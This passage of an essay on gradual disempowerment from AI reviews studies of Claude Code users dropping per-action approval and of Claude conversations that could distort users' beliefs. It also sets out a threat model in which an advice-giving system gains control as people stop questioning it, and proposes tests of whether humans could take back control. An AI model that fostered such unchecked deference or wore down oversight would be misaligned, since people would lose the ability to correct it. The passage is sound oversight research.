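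Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. But one of them writes, in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, that even fully aligned representatives might not solve problems that require everyone to act together. Each side in an arms race could have a brilliant, loyal diplomat and still not trust the other side's promises. The commenter is unsure, and thinks it depends on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

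Loyal agents would therefore help most when a person's main problem is a lack of expertise, as with the insurer. When the problem is that nobody wants to be first to slow down, people would also need agreements they could verify and enforce.

### How much have people handed over?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, the money agents spend without supervision, and the share of popular content that people create. The available data from 2026 are much narrower and come mostly from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers.

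*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study, found that new users let the agent take every action without their approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people who had used it about 750 times. The default setting at the time required a person to approve each action. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the agent's work between one human message and the next), compared with 5 percent for newer users. Many experienced users seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for problems instead.

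The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026. The study concludes that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption lags behind ability.

Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the figure alone does not prove that users were careless. The company also reports that automatic approval did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, and that business users who adopted it completed about 25 percent more code changes.

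Anthropic sells the tool, and keen adopters may have been more productive anyway. Still, these figures fit Kulveit and colleagues' account of how delegation spreads. Each user has a good reason to stop checking, and those who stop appear to get more done. But programmers are a special case because they can usually test a change and undo it, and the same evidence would be much more worrying if it came from judges or benefits officers.

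*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for harm to individual judgement in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, though users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. The study does not treat deferring to an AI as harmful in itself. It suggests that teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone before fully autonomous agents do. If those teams outcompete people working alone but their work reflects human values less well, people could lose influence even with a person still involved in every decision.

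A single test before release may miss a gradual loss of human influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains control as its user stops questioning it. A person who checks every investment tip in January may follow them all without checking by June, even though the adviser's abilities have not changed. To detect this, researchers would need to study the same users over time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends similar long-term studies for armed forces but says that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal definition.

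*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Counting how often people override agents is not enough to apply this standard, because a low rate could mean either that the agents work well or that nobody is checking. A better test would be to have a ministry or company work without its agents for a week, or reverse a sample of their decisions, and record what it could no longer do. Repeating this every year would show whether taking back control was becoming harder.
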